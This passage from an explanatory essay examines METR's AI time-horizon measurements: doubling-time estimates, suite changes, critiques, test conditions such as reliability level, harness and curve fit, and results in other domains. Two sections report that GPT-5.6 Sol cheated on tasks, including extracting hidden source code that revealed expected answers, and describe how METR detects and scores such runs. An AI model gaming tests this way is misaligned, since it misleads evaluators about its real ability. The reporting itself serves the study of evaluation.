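All three rates on the expanded suite are correct summaries of METR's data, but the fastest implies almost five times as much growth in a year as the slowest. The first row mixes results from the two suites because METR didn't rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks and used their horizons from the original suite.

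The headline of the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, "Now 10x/Year", gives only the recent trend. The post's summary adds that growth was about three times a year before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

The two suites also give different results, although both consist of software tasks. On the new tasks, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. This is a real example of the problem with task weights described earlier. Changing the mix of tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, even though the tasks were largely the same.

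The recent rates are less certain than the long-run one because they rest on fewer models and depend heavily on the longest tasks. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. Kwa's note credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with the point that if those estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a separate error in how the curves were fitted. Fixing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, which would lengthen the 89-day figure by only a few days.

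Newer models have made the suite less useful. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says even the expanded suite was nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do most of it. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artifact. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its online tracker but warned that the suite can't reliably measure such long horizons.

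When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored such runs, so a single number would have reflected METR's scoring rule as much as the model's ability.

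Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next capability update in November 2026. According to Newsroom America, it adds much longer and more open-ended tasks than the original suite had. These could support a broader claim than the old tasks did. But if the mix of tasks has changed, a difference between the old and new doubling times isn't by itself evidence that progress has sped up or slowed down.

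### The one-month projection

Kwa and colleagues also projected when AI would reach a time horizon of one month, which they counted as 167 working hours. They chose a month partly because new employees finish settling in and start to produce value at around that point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model when they first published the paper, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. One month is 200 times as long, or 7.6 doublings. At seven months per doubling, reaching it would take about four and a half years from early 2025, which matches the paper's central estimate of mid-2029. The 80% interval ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

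The forecast also depends on the period used to measure the trend. If progress followed the 2024–2025 trend instead, the paper put half the probability on late 2026 and 2027, but it reported little confidence in that forecast because it relied on only seven models.

By contrast, the projection is not very sensitive to the absolute measurements. The March 2025 announcement says that a tenfold error in them would change the arrival date by only about two years. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at 7 months per doubling.

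The two-year interval covers only measurement error. It leaves out possible changes in the trend and doubts about external validity, which Kwa and colleagues say account for most of their uncertainty. The projection also extends past the suite's longest tasks, which take about 30 hours. The trend may not stay exponential, either. A system that could do anything a person can might have no upper limit on its horizon, in which case growth would eventually become faster than exponential. Kwa points out that a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project is so sensitive to this that changing a single parameter can move its forecast for the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

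### How the wording changed

The scope of the projection differs between METR's texts. The March 2025 announcement said, without attaching a condition, that extrapolating the trend "predicts" that in under five years agents will be able to do a large fraction of software tasks that take people days or weeks. Its conclusion dropped the word "software" and said that AI systems would be able to carry out month-long projects if the trend continued to the end of the decade.

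The paper's wording was more careful from early on. A version with the same results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet already began its forecast with "If these results generalize to real-world software tasks". A footnote distinguished the forecast, which was about a one-month horizon on software tasks, from "one-month AGI" (artificial general intelligence). This is the researcher Richard Ngo's term for an AI that outperforms most knowledgeable people on most tasks when they have a month to work. The footnote added that an AI with a one-month software horizon might still be very capable in general, because abilities in different areas have tended to improve together.

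Changing "Long Tasks" to "Long Software Tasks" therefore brought the title into line with a limit the paper had already stated. But the abstract of the NeurIPS version still says that "frontier AI time horizon" has been doubling about every seven months, without mentioning software in that sentence. A journalist is most likely to quote that sentence, and adding "on software tasks" would have fixed it.

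### What Kwa conceded and what he defended

Kwa wrote his January 2026 note because he thought many people overstated the precision of METR's measurements and drew conclusions that the evidence didn't fully support. He didn't withdraw any of the paper's main results.

Kwa's most important concession is about very long tasks. The suite's tasks are self-contained, whereas most jobs that take people months require collaboration. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project with ordinary feedback from a manager, or do the whole job alone. He says there is no right answer, because METR has no tasks that involve repeated exchanges with a person. The phrase "a three-year time horizon" therefore doesn't yet have a clear meaning, which is a worse problem than a wide error bar. He adds that METR never defined its task distribution very precisely, so reasonable people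 could extend the suite in different ways and get quite different trends.

He also explains that a time horizon measures how much human labour an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. People often misread it as how long the AI can work by itself, but AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do much faster than people would.

Kwa still defends the long-run rate of one doubling every six to seven months, and the projection that the time horizon will reach one month in about 2030 if that rate holds. He thinks these were the most important numbers in the paper, more important than any particular model's horizon. He also limits the conclusion to the rate of improvement on software and research tasks. This claim is narrower than the one METR announced in 2025, but the evidence for it is much stronger than for any claim about AI in general.

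### "Against the METR graph"

In *Against the METR graph*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, Witkin argues that even the narrow claim fails. He says nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from the benchmark. METR did not comment before publication, but its tracker and Kwa's note answer several of the objections.

Witkin first objects that the tasks are unrealistic. A program scores them, mistakes rarely do much harm, and the environment seldom changes while the agent works. METR agrees, and on its tracker it calls the tasks much "cleaner" than real work and says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate jobs. The objection rules out headlines about jobs, but it doesn't show whether the trend on clean tasks is correct.

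He mainly criticizes the human completion times. METR recruited its testers mostly through its employees' professional networks. The study used 286 successful attempts on the 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task, and some people attempted several tasks. METR paid by the hour, so slower work earned more, although there were bonuses for success and speed. In recordings of 50 attempts, METR found that people spent 25% to 75% of their time on short tasks reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

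METR partly concedes this point too. On its tracker, it says the human times are probably longer than an expert would need because the testers knew so little about the projects, which is why METR makes the comparison with a new hire or freelancer. This is a reasonable answer if the headline includes the comparison, but most headlines just say "humans", and Witkin is right that a few people from METR's networks can't represent everyone.

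The usual defence is that overestimating human completion times by the same factor on every task would leave the slope unchanged. Witkin replies that the errors may not be uniform. A better-matched expert can't do a five-second task much faster, but might do a five-hour task in one hour. Using such experts' times would then shorten the long tasks more than the short ones, which would lengthen the doubling time.

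Going from five hours to one removes about 2.3 doublings. At 196 days each, there are about 12.6 doublings between GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so removing 2.3 raises the long-run doubling time to about 240 days. The recent trend changes more because it covers only six doublings, from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the expanded suite. Removing 2.3 of those raises the 89-day doubling time to about 145 days. If Witkin is right about the human times, the long-run rate is still within METR's range of one to four doublings a year, but the 89-day estimate of the recent doubling time is much too short.

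METR has said less about another of his objections, that models may have seen the answers in training. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the study. Eleven of those contained tasks with public solutions, and the tasks in another ten were public. If newer models have memorized more of this material, some of the measured progress is not real. Kwa's note doesn't discuss this. METR could test it by recalculating the trend using only the 14 identified families with nothing public, though that might be too few for a precise answer.

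In the comments on Transformer, a reader objected that the graph clearly contains some information, and asked Witkin for predictions that METR could check. Witkin answered that the graph shouldn't change anyone's mind at all. But in the same discussion he accepted that it is decent evidence that AI is improving at software engineering, and said only that the noise hides how fast. The calculation above suggests that he is too pessimistic about how well the graph shows the long-run rate. His criticism is much stronger against the claim that progress has recently accelerated, and against any claim about what "humans" take five hours to do.

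## The same tasks under different test conditions

A claim can name the right tasks and still mislead if it leaves out how researchers ran and scored them. Changing one condition can make a result several times larger or smaller. Most conditions clearly change the measured level of capability, but their effect on the rate of improvement is often smaller or unknown. A headline about what AI can do therefore has to state more of its test conditions than one about how fast AI is improving.

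### Reliability level

A time horizon depends on the success rate at which researchers read it off the fitted curve. To get the 80% horizon from METR's logistic model, set p to 0.8 and solve for the task length t:

β(log₂ h − log₂ t) = ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39

Kwa and colleagues reported a 50% horizon h of 110 minutes for o3. If a model has that horizon and β is 0.6, its 80% horizon is 1.39/0.6, or about 2.3 doublings, below its 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is then about 22 minutes, or five times shorter, in line with the paper's finding that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

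The same formula gives horizons for stricter success rates, and shows how much they depend on β.

| Success rate | Horizon if β = 0.6 | Horizon if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 110 minutes | 110 minutes |
| 80% | 22 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 95% | 3.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |
| 99% | 33 seconds | 11 seconds |

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar. He wrote in May 2026, after METR's chart showed Claude Mythos Preview completing 16-hour tasks half the time. Marcus considers reliability the main problem with generative AI, and says that a graph based on 50% success does not address it. He adds that the model had "broken" the chart only at the 50% level, since the same tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%. Without data at 95% or 99%, he says, nobody knows whether the curves at those levels will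 keep rising.

METR's reasons for using 50% are mostly practical. METR says on its tracker that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and that these would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time. A few faulty tasks would also matter much more. If one task in a hundred has a broken check, a perfect model scores 99%, and a single real failure would put a model below the threshold. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks of an airline customer-service benchmark had understated agents' performance by nearly 50% on a measure that requires success in five attempts out of five.

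The choice of success threshold has had little effect on the measured rate. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 204 days for the 80% horizon and 207 days for the 50% horizon. The two can match because, under the formula, the 80% horizon is 1.39/β doublings behind the 50% horizon, and that gap is constant if β is the same for every model. In its March 2026 post on modelling choices, METR compared several versions of the curve by how well they predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, and the version with a single β for all models did best.

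Marcus is therefore right that a 50% horizon overstates what AI can do reliably, but the doubling time also holds at an 80% success rate. METR expects a similar trend at higher success rates, which is reasonable, but it has not tested this.

Whether a 50% success rate is good enough depends on who checks the work. One commenter on Marcus's article points out that a researcher can keep the good results and discard the rest, but a company that sends the output straight to customers can't. Even with unlimited retries and a perfect checker, GPT-5 would complete only about two thirds of the tasks near its time horizon, because it always failed on the rest.

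### Human reference group

The phrase "tasks that take a human an hour" is unclear unless the writer says which humans. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's maintainers to work on real issues in METR's own code. One issue was a plotting script that crashed because it couldn't find a file. A maintainer fixed it in 5 minutes and a contractor in 81. Another issue required changing how a statistical analysis weighted its data. A maintainer took 20 minutes, while a contractor took 113 and submitted a solution that still needed changes.

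The AI results fit the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. The easiest issue for the maintainers was writing simple comments in ten Python files, which took them 5 minutes and a contractor 93. OpenAI's o1 had a time horizon of about 39 minutes. With a β of 0.6, the logistic model predicts that o1 would succeed 86% of the time on a 5-minute task and 32% of the time on a 93-minute one. On this issue, o1 failed all eight attempts. Kwa and colleagues say the contractors often lacked knowledge of the tools, while the models knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of the code.

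At these ratios, a task that takes a contractor an hour would take a maintainer between 3 and 12 minutes. A manager who reads that AI can do "tasks that take a human an hour" will probably think of an hour of work by their own staff, who know the company's code. For work like METR's, that reading would overstate the AI's horizon by a factor of 5 to 18, or 16 to 29 months of progress if the horizon doubles every seven months.

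This evidence comes from only four timed comparisons. The gap is probably smaller on METR's main suite, because METR designed those tasks to need little context. Kwa and colleagues also think their contractors were more skilled than the average software engineer, which would mean that most engineers would take longer on the suite's tasks than the measured times.

"Takes a human an hour" also leaves out failed attempts, because METR bases task lengths on successful ones. On longer tasks, often fewer than half of the contractors' attempts succeeded. When METR applied its method to the contractors, their 50% time horizon was about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. METR considers this artificially low because its payments encouraged people to guess or give up early. Still, the result means an AI with a two-hour horizon isn't necessarily worse at eight-hour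 tasks than the people METR hired.

The measured rate of progress can also depend on whose completion times are used. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects, with estimates of how long each fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours with the code. METR's contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four tasks estimated at under 15 minutes, but two to three hours on two tasks estimated at one to four hours.

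The estimates were too low mainly for the easy tasks, so they lowered the horizons of weak models more than those of strong ones. Kwa and colleagues think this helped make the trend steeper on SWE-bench Verified, where the doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. This gives some support to Witkin's objection that errors in human times may not be uniform, although here the errors made progress look faster because the easy tasks' times were too short, not because the hard tasks' times were too long.

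### Automatic tests and human review

Automatic tests check whether code does what it should, but a project's maintainers also want the code to be readable, documented and easy to change. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two standards on 18 tasks that had taken the maintainers of two large open-source projects an average of 1.3 hours each. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's solutions by hand and judged that none was ready to merge into the projects' code.

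Four of the 15 solutions passed all the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a solution that passed, about a third of the time the original work took. So the agent did useful work, but a headline saying it "completed" the tasks would be wrong by the maintainers' standards.

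With only fifteen solutions, finding none ready to merge doesn't rule out a true success rate as high as about 18%. Both projects also have strict standards that many software teams don't share.

In a larger study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 changes written by five AI models. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this strictness, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic scores, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

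Improvement also looked slower under human review, by 9.6 percentage points a year. METR calls this weak evidence for two reasons. The standard error was 5.5 points, and when METR included only models that were the best available at release, the gap shrank to 4.1 points with an even larger standard error. The evidence that human review affects the level of performance is much stronger than the evidence that it affects the trend.

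METR doesn't conclude that the models can't write acceptable code. The models had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, and better instructions might fix many of the problems. If a model scores 60% on SWE-bench Verified, the score supports the claim that its code passes the tests for 60% of the issues, but not that the model can resolve 60% of real issues without help.

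### How to count cheating

Evaluators also have to decide what to do when a model passes a test by breaking the rules. METR (2026) calculated three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same runs, changing only how it counted runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
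| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring whether the model will do the work as instructed, but it can understate ability, because a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

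The usual rule also depends on catching cheating. METR searches the runs with keywords and language models, and human reviewers check the flagged runs. Any cheating that the search or the reviewers miss still counts as success. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another group could get a different result with the same tasks and rule.

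METR doesn't consider any of the three values robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. That is reasonable in a risk assessment, but the conclusion isn't new evidence for the trend, since METR relied on the trend to reach it.

### Harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games in which an AI agent must work out the rules and goals for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, both published on the day the model launched in September 2026.

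The main difference was how much of its earlier work the model could reuse. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward notes selected by the model, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The higher-scoring run cost about $19,000 and the lower-scoring one $26,000, so a bigger budget doesn't explain the higher score.

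The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points higher than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

OpenAI's launch announcement said that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%, in a sentence that didn't mention the harness. News reports compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The apparent gain was 92 points, but the gain on the Standard harness was 55, and the other 37 came from changing the harness. The Next Web acknowledged that its launch coverage had made this comparison without noting that the harnesses differed. By contrast, the headline of Buntz (2026), *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, gives both results and the reason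 they differ.

The higher score may be the right one. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official harness had understated GPT-5.6 Sol's ability. OpenAI had turned on settings that retain reasoning and condense long conversations. It has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support its point that these settings greatly affect scores.

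The harness should suit the claim. A harness built for one company's model is good for testing what a customer could get from that model with the right settings. To show that one model is better than another, researchers should run both on the same harness, or give each the harness that suits it best. If they switch from one approach to the other partway through a trend, they will attribute improvements in the harness to the models. If the claim is about AI systems as a whole, those improvements count as progress, but the writer should say that they are included.

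A low score can come from a weak model or from a harness that limits it, and it can be hard to tell which from the score alone. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases in which tool-use errors accounted for half or more of an agent's failures, and others in which adding a missing tool raised performance by over 10%. They therefore recommend reading logs of the agent's actions.

### The range of the tasks and the shape of the curve

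METR's warning that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable follows from the length of its tasks. To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and others that it usually fails. No task in the suite takes people more than 30 hours, which is less than twice the 16-hour limit. With a β of 0.6, a model with a 110-minute horizon would succeed on a 30-hour task only 8% of the time, but a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed 37% of the time. The suite therefore has no tasks long enough for the stronger model to nearly always fail.

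With so little data at the long end, small choices can make a large difference. METR rescored Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from about 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there make the whole curve shallower. A shallower curve takes longer to fall to 50%, which raises the 50% horizon, but it drops below 80% sooner, which lowers the 80% horizon. With the failures removed, the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

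This also affects the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. Under the standard fit, METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6 and a 50% horizon roughly ten times as long. With the careless failures removed, the 50% horizon is back to between four and five times the 80% horizon. So the larger gap for this model is at least partly due to the curve METR chose.

METR tried eleven other ways of fitting the curve to the same results. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable fits gave horizons that varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and about 2 at 80%. Across recent models, they lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Most of these values were within METR's original confidence intervals, which were very wide.

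A handful of tasks can matter as much as the choice of curve. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because of its high scores on a few machine learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on them, and METR suspects the drop is mostly noise from the small number of tasks. Estimates of shorter horizons have also relied on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's data had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that included the horizons of the best models of 2025.

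Errors in the human times add more uncertainty. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The longest tasks in the suite are probably shorter than METR recorded, because the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

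These corrections mostly lower the 50% horizons of the newest models, so they would make recent progress look slower. The curve has a fairly small effect on the rate, though. Even if the full 35% reduction applied to Claude Opus 4.5 and none of it to GPT-4o, the doubling time since 2024 would rise only from 89 to about 99 days.

### The effects compared

Each row of the table changes one condition while the tasks stay the same. The effect sizes come from different models and studies, so you can't simply multiply them to get a combined effect.

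| Condition | What changed | Effect on the level | Effect on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability level | 50% to 80% success | Horizon 4 to 6 times shorter | Almost none: doubling time of 207 or 204 days |
| Human reference group | Maintainers to contractors | Tasks take 5 to 18 times as long | Not measured, but none if the ratio is constant |
| Scoring rule | Automatic tests to maintainers' review | Score 24 points lower | Weak evidence of slower improvement |
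| Treatment of cheating | Failure to success | Horizon rises from 11.3 to over 270 hours | Not measured |
| Harness | Standard to Provider Adapter | Score rises from 62.7% to 99.9% | Not measured, but misleading if a trend mixes harnesses |
| Curve fit | Standard to other reasonable curves | For recent models, 50% horizon up to 35% lower and 80% horizon up to 100% higher | Recent growth in the 50% horizon slightly slower |

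## The same measurement on other kinds of task

Changing the test conditions mostly changed the level of a time horizon, but changing the tasks can also change its growth rate. Whether a headline about "AI" in general is justified depends on how much that rate varies between kinds of task. Researchers have applied METR's method, or something close to it, to other software tasks, mathematics, driving, cyberattacks and thousands of tasks from ordinary jobs.

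### Other software tasks

Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, the closest test, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks. The difference may be due to human time estimates that were too low for easy issues.

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 51 minutes |
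| Growth between them | 2.6 doublings | 5.9 doublings |

Kwa and colleagues counted each issue in the "under 15 minutes" group as 3.9 minutes of work, but their contractors averaged 32.9 minutes on the four they tried. A weak model's horizon depends mostly on that group. If we multiply Claude 3 Opus's horizon by 8.4, the ratio of those two times, it rises to about 7 minutes, and the growth between the two models falls to 2.9 doublings, close to the 2.6 on METR's tasks. This correction is rough because it rests on four timed issues, but it suggests that most of the extra speed comes from the time estimates. SWE-bench Verified is therefore good evidence that rapid growth isn't peculiar to METR's suite, but it doesn't give much support to the claim that AI improves twice as fast on real code.

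SWE-bench issues still come with clear descriptions and automatic tests, which a lot of real work lacks. To see whether this matters, Kwa and colleagues scored their HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, adding one point for each factor that applied. These include whether the agent could easily make an irreversible mistake, whether the environment changes while it works, and whether it has to coordinate in real time. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

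Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to what the task's length predicted. But models improved at a similar pace on messy and clean tasks. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025.

Witkin notes that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and argues that this should have been METR's main result. The two findings are compatible if models did much worse on the long messy tasks than on the short ones, which is plausible because the messier tasks in the suite tend to be longer. His figure measures the level of performance, not the rate of improvement.

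The messiness result has a different weakness as evidence about rates. Even METR's messiest tasks are cleaner than writing a research paper, so similar trends in the messier and less messy halves of the suite are weak evidence about trends on work with a messiness score of 9 or more. METR also chose factors that it expected to trouble the models of the time, so the messiness penalty may differ for later models.

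### Science, mathematics, computer use and driving

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated horizons for other kinds of task without running new experiments. METR picked nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many frontier models and some basis for estimating how long the tasks take humans.

When a benchmark reported results for individual tasks or difficulty groups, METR fitted its usual logistic curve, adjusted for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Many benchmarks report only an overall percentage. For those, METR assumed that β, the steepness of the curve, was 0.6, as on its own suite, and then searched for the horizon at which the curve would predict the reported score.

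Suppose every task on a benchmark takes people four minutes and a model scores 20%. Assuming a β of 0.6, the model's horizon is 2.3 doublings below four minutes, or about 48 seconds. If the true β is 1.2, the horizon is about 108 seconds. The assumed β matters more the further a score is from 50%. When METR tried this shortcut on its own suite, the horizons were within a factor of two of the original estimates.

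The results fell into three groups:

- **Science questions, mathematics contests and coding.** Models had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. METR's own suite was in the middle of this group.
- **Computer use.** On OSWorld and WebArena, where models operate desktop programs and websites, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate.
- **Driving.** The horizon of Tesla's driver-assistance software, FSD, grew by about 0.6 doublings a year, or one doubling every 20 months.

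METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, but exponential growth can still be slow. Over five years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows by a factor of about 33,000, while one that doubles every 20 months grows by a factor of 8.

The driving result should have an even narrower label than "self-driving". METR took a public tracking website's figures for the average distance between necessary driver takeovers and converted them to minutes. If takeovers happen at a constant rate, once every k minutes on average, the chance of driving for t minutes without one is e^(−t/k). This equals 50% when t is k × ln 2, so a car that needs one takeover an hour has a horizon of about 42 minutes. But drivers may switch the software on only in conditions they know it can handle. METR also thinks Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is probably far ahead of Tesla, but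 Waymo doesn't publish the data needed for this calculation.

Some of the human times were also rough. For the MATH benchmark, Kwa timed himself on 28 questions without a calculator and got 24 right. For LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, he used the times he remembered from practising for job interviews. METR treats each benchmark's result as fairly noisy and puts more weight on the overall pattern. This seems right, although nine noisy estimates can share a bias. For example, METR says that people may tend to build benchmarks for fields where progress is about to happen.

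### What a 50-fold gap means

METR's results for computer use are roughly what a constant gap between software and computer use would produce. A 50-fold gap is about 5.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use would reach each horizon about 23 months after software does. The range of 40 to 100 times gives a lag of 21 to 27 months, which is consistent with METR's summary of "about two years".

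When the horizon for software is 100 minutes, the horizon for computer use is two minutes. How far computer use lags behind software depends on the doubling time. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, this 50-fold gap means a lag of more than three years.

Kwa had predicted this kind of pattern in May 2025, in the comments on Ho's *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (2025). Ho argued that horizons vary by orders of magnitude between domains, so the METR chart doesn't show that AI can do most of the tasks that people do in an hour. One commenter expected slower progress on benchmarks that track economic output more closely. Kwa replied that he expected those benchmarks to be harder by a constant factor, with progress at similar rates.

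Computer use fits Kwa's prediction so far, but driving doesn't. METR had almost no other domains with short horizons, so it couldn't tell whether weak domains usually catch up, keep pace or stagnate. Its estimate for OSWorld is particularly uncertain because it had to assume β. OSWorld's makers found that more than 75% of the failures they sampled involved inaccurate mouse clicks. If a narrow problem like this is the main obstacle, fixing it could quickly close much of the gap.

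Ho's most extreme example is chess. He cites a calculation by the researcher Tamay Besiroglu suggesting that chess programs already had horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s. The conversion from chess ratings to hours is speculative, but whatever the exact figure, anyone who had used chess to judge what computers could do in other work would have been badly wrong.

### Where length is a poor measure of difficulty

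A time horizon only makes sense if longer tasks are harder for AI systems. The computer scientist Deborah Raji, who co-wrote the 2021 critique of "general" benchmarks, doubts that longer tasks are necessarily harder, and her doubt is justified for some kinds of task. METR checked the relationship on each benchmark and excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if β was below 0.25 for more than half of the models. A β below 0.25 means that doubling a task's length raises the odds of failure by less than 28%.

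Questions about videos failed the test. On the benchmark Video-MME, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slow decline would give a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which is a poor measure of what the model can do. A person with a video player can skip to the relevant part, so a question about a long film may need no more steps than one about a short clip.

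METR then tested whether irrelevant footage was hiding a relationship between video length and success rate. It ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which records how much of each video a viewer needs to see to answer. That length made little or no difference to the success rate, which fell by about 0.9 percentage points with each doubling (95% confidence interval from a drop of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3).

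A job's price can also fail to predict whether a model will complete it. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with the fees that clients paid. METR expected results like those on other realistic software benchmarks, but o1's success had no significant correlation with the price range of the job. A headline claim that AI "can now do $1,000 jobs" would therefore be misleading, because the model might do about as well on more expensive ones. METR recommends reporting the share of jobs completed or money earned instead.

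Task length can also reflect other kinds of difficulty. On LiveCodeBench, success falls very steeply with task length. If length had the same effect there as on METR's suite, the hard problems would have to take people about 40 times as long as the easy ones to explain the drop. By Kwa's estimates they take five times as long, so they are probably harder in other ways too. The link between length and success can also weaken as models improve, as it did on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, where the best models did about as well on the longer questions as on the shorter ones.

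Raji's objection means that researchers have to check again in each new domain whether task length predicts success before they report a horizon there. It doesn't undermine the trend on METR's own suite, where length predicts success fairly well across models of different ability.

### Cybersecurity

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own time-horizon series, in which models try to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained computer systems. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Unlike METR, it focuses on the 80% horizon, and it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that results stay comparable over time.

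AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a doubling time of 8 months from its November 2025 estimate and 4.7 months, counted from late 2024, from its February 2026 estimate. That revision raised the implied growth from 2.8 to 5.9 times a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI said it was unclear whether they marked a new, faster trend. A headline that quotes an AISI doubling time needs to give both the date of the estimate and the period it covers.

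The February estimate doesn't depend on any single model, since it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever one is left out. The estimates for the newest models are much less reliable because AISI's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest is 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the token limit. Without the limit, AISI can't calculate a horizon because success rates are too high. The published horizons therefore understate what the models can do with a larger token budget.

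AISI repeatedly calls its suite "narrow" and warns that its tasks cover only some of the skills needed for real attacks. It also spells out what one of its results means, estimating that Claude Sonnet 4.5, in AISI's setup and with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes, as long as the tasks resemble those in the suite. That sentence includes the system, success rate, token limit, human reference group and task distribution, and is short enough for a news report.

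AISI calculates that METR's results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks since late 2024, close to AISI's own figure of 4.7 months for cybersecurity tasks. This agreement is useful evidence because the two organisations used different tasks. But METR's suite also includes cybersecurity, so the two series are better seen as measurements of related fields than of very different ones.

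### Two collections of paid work

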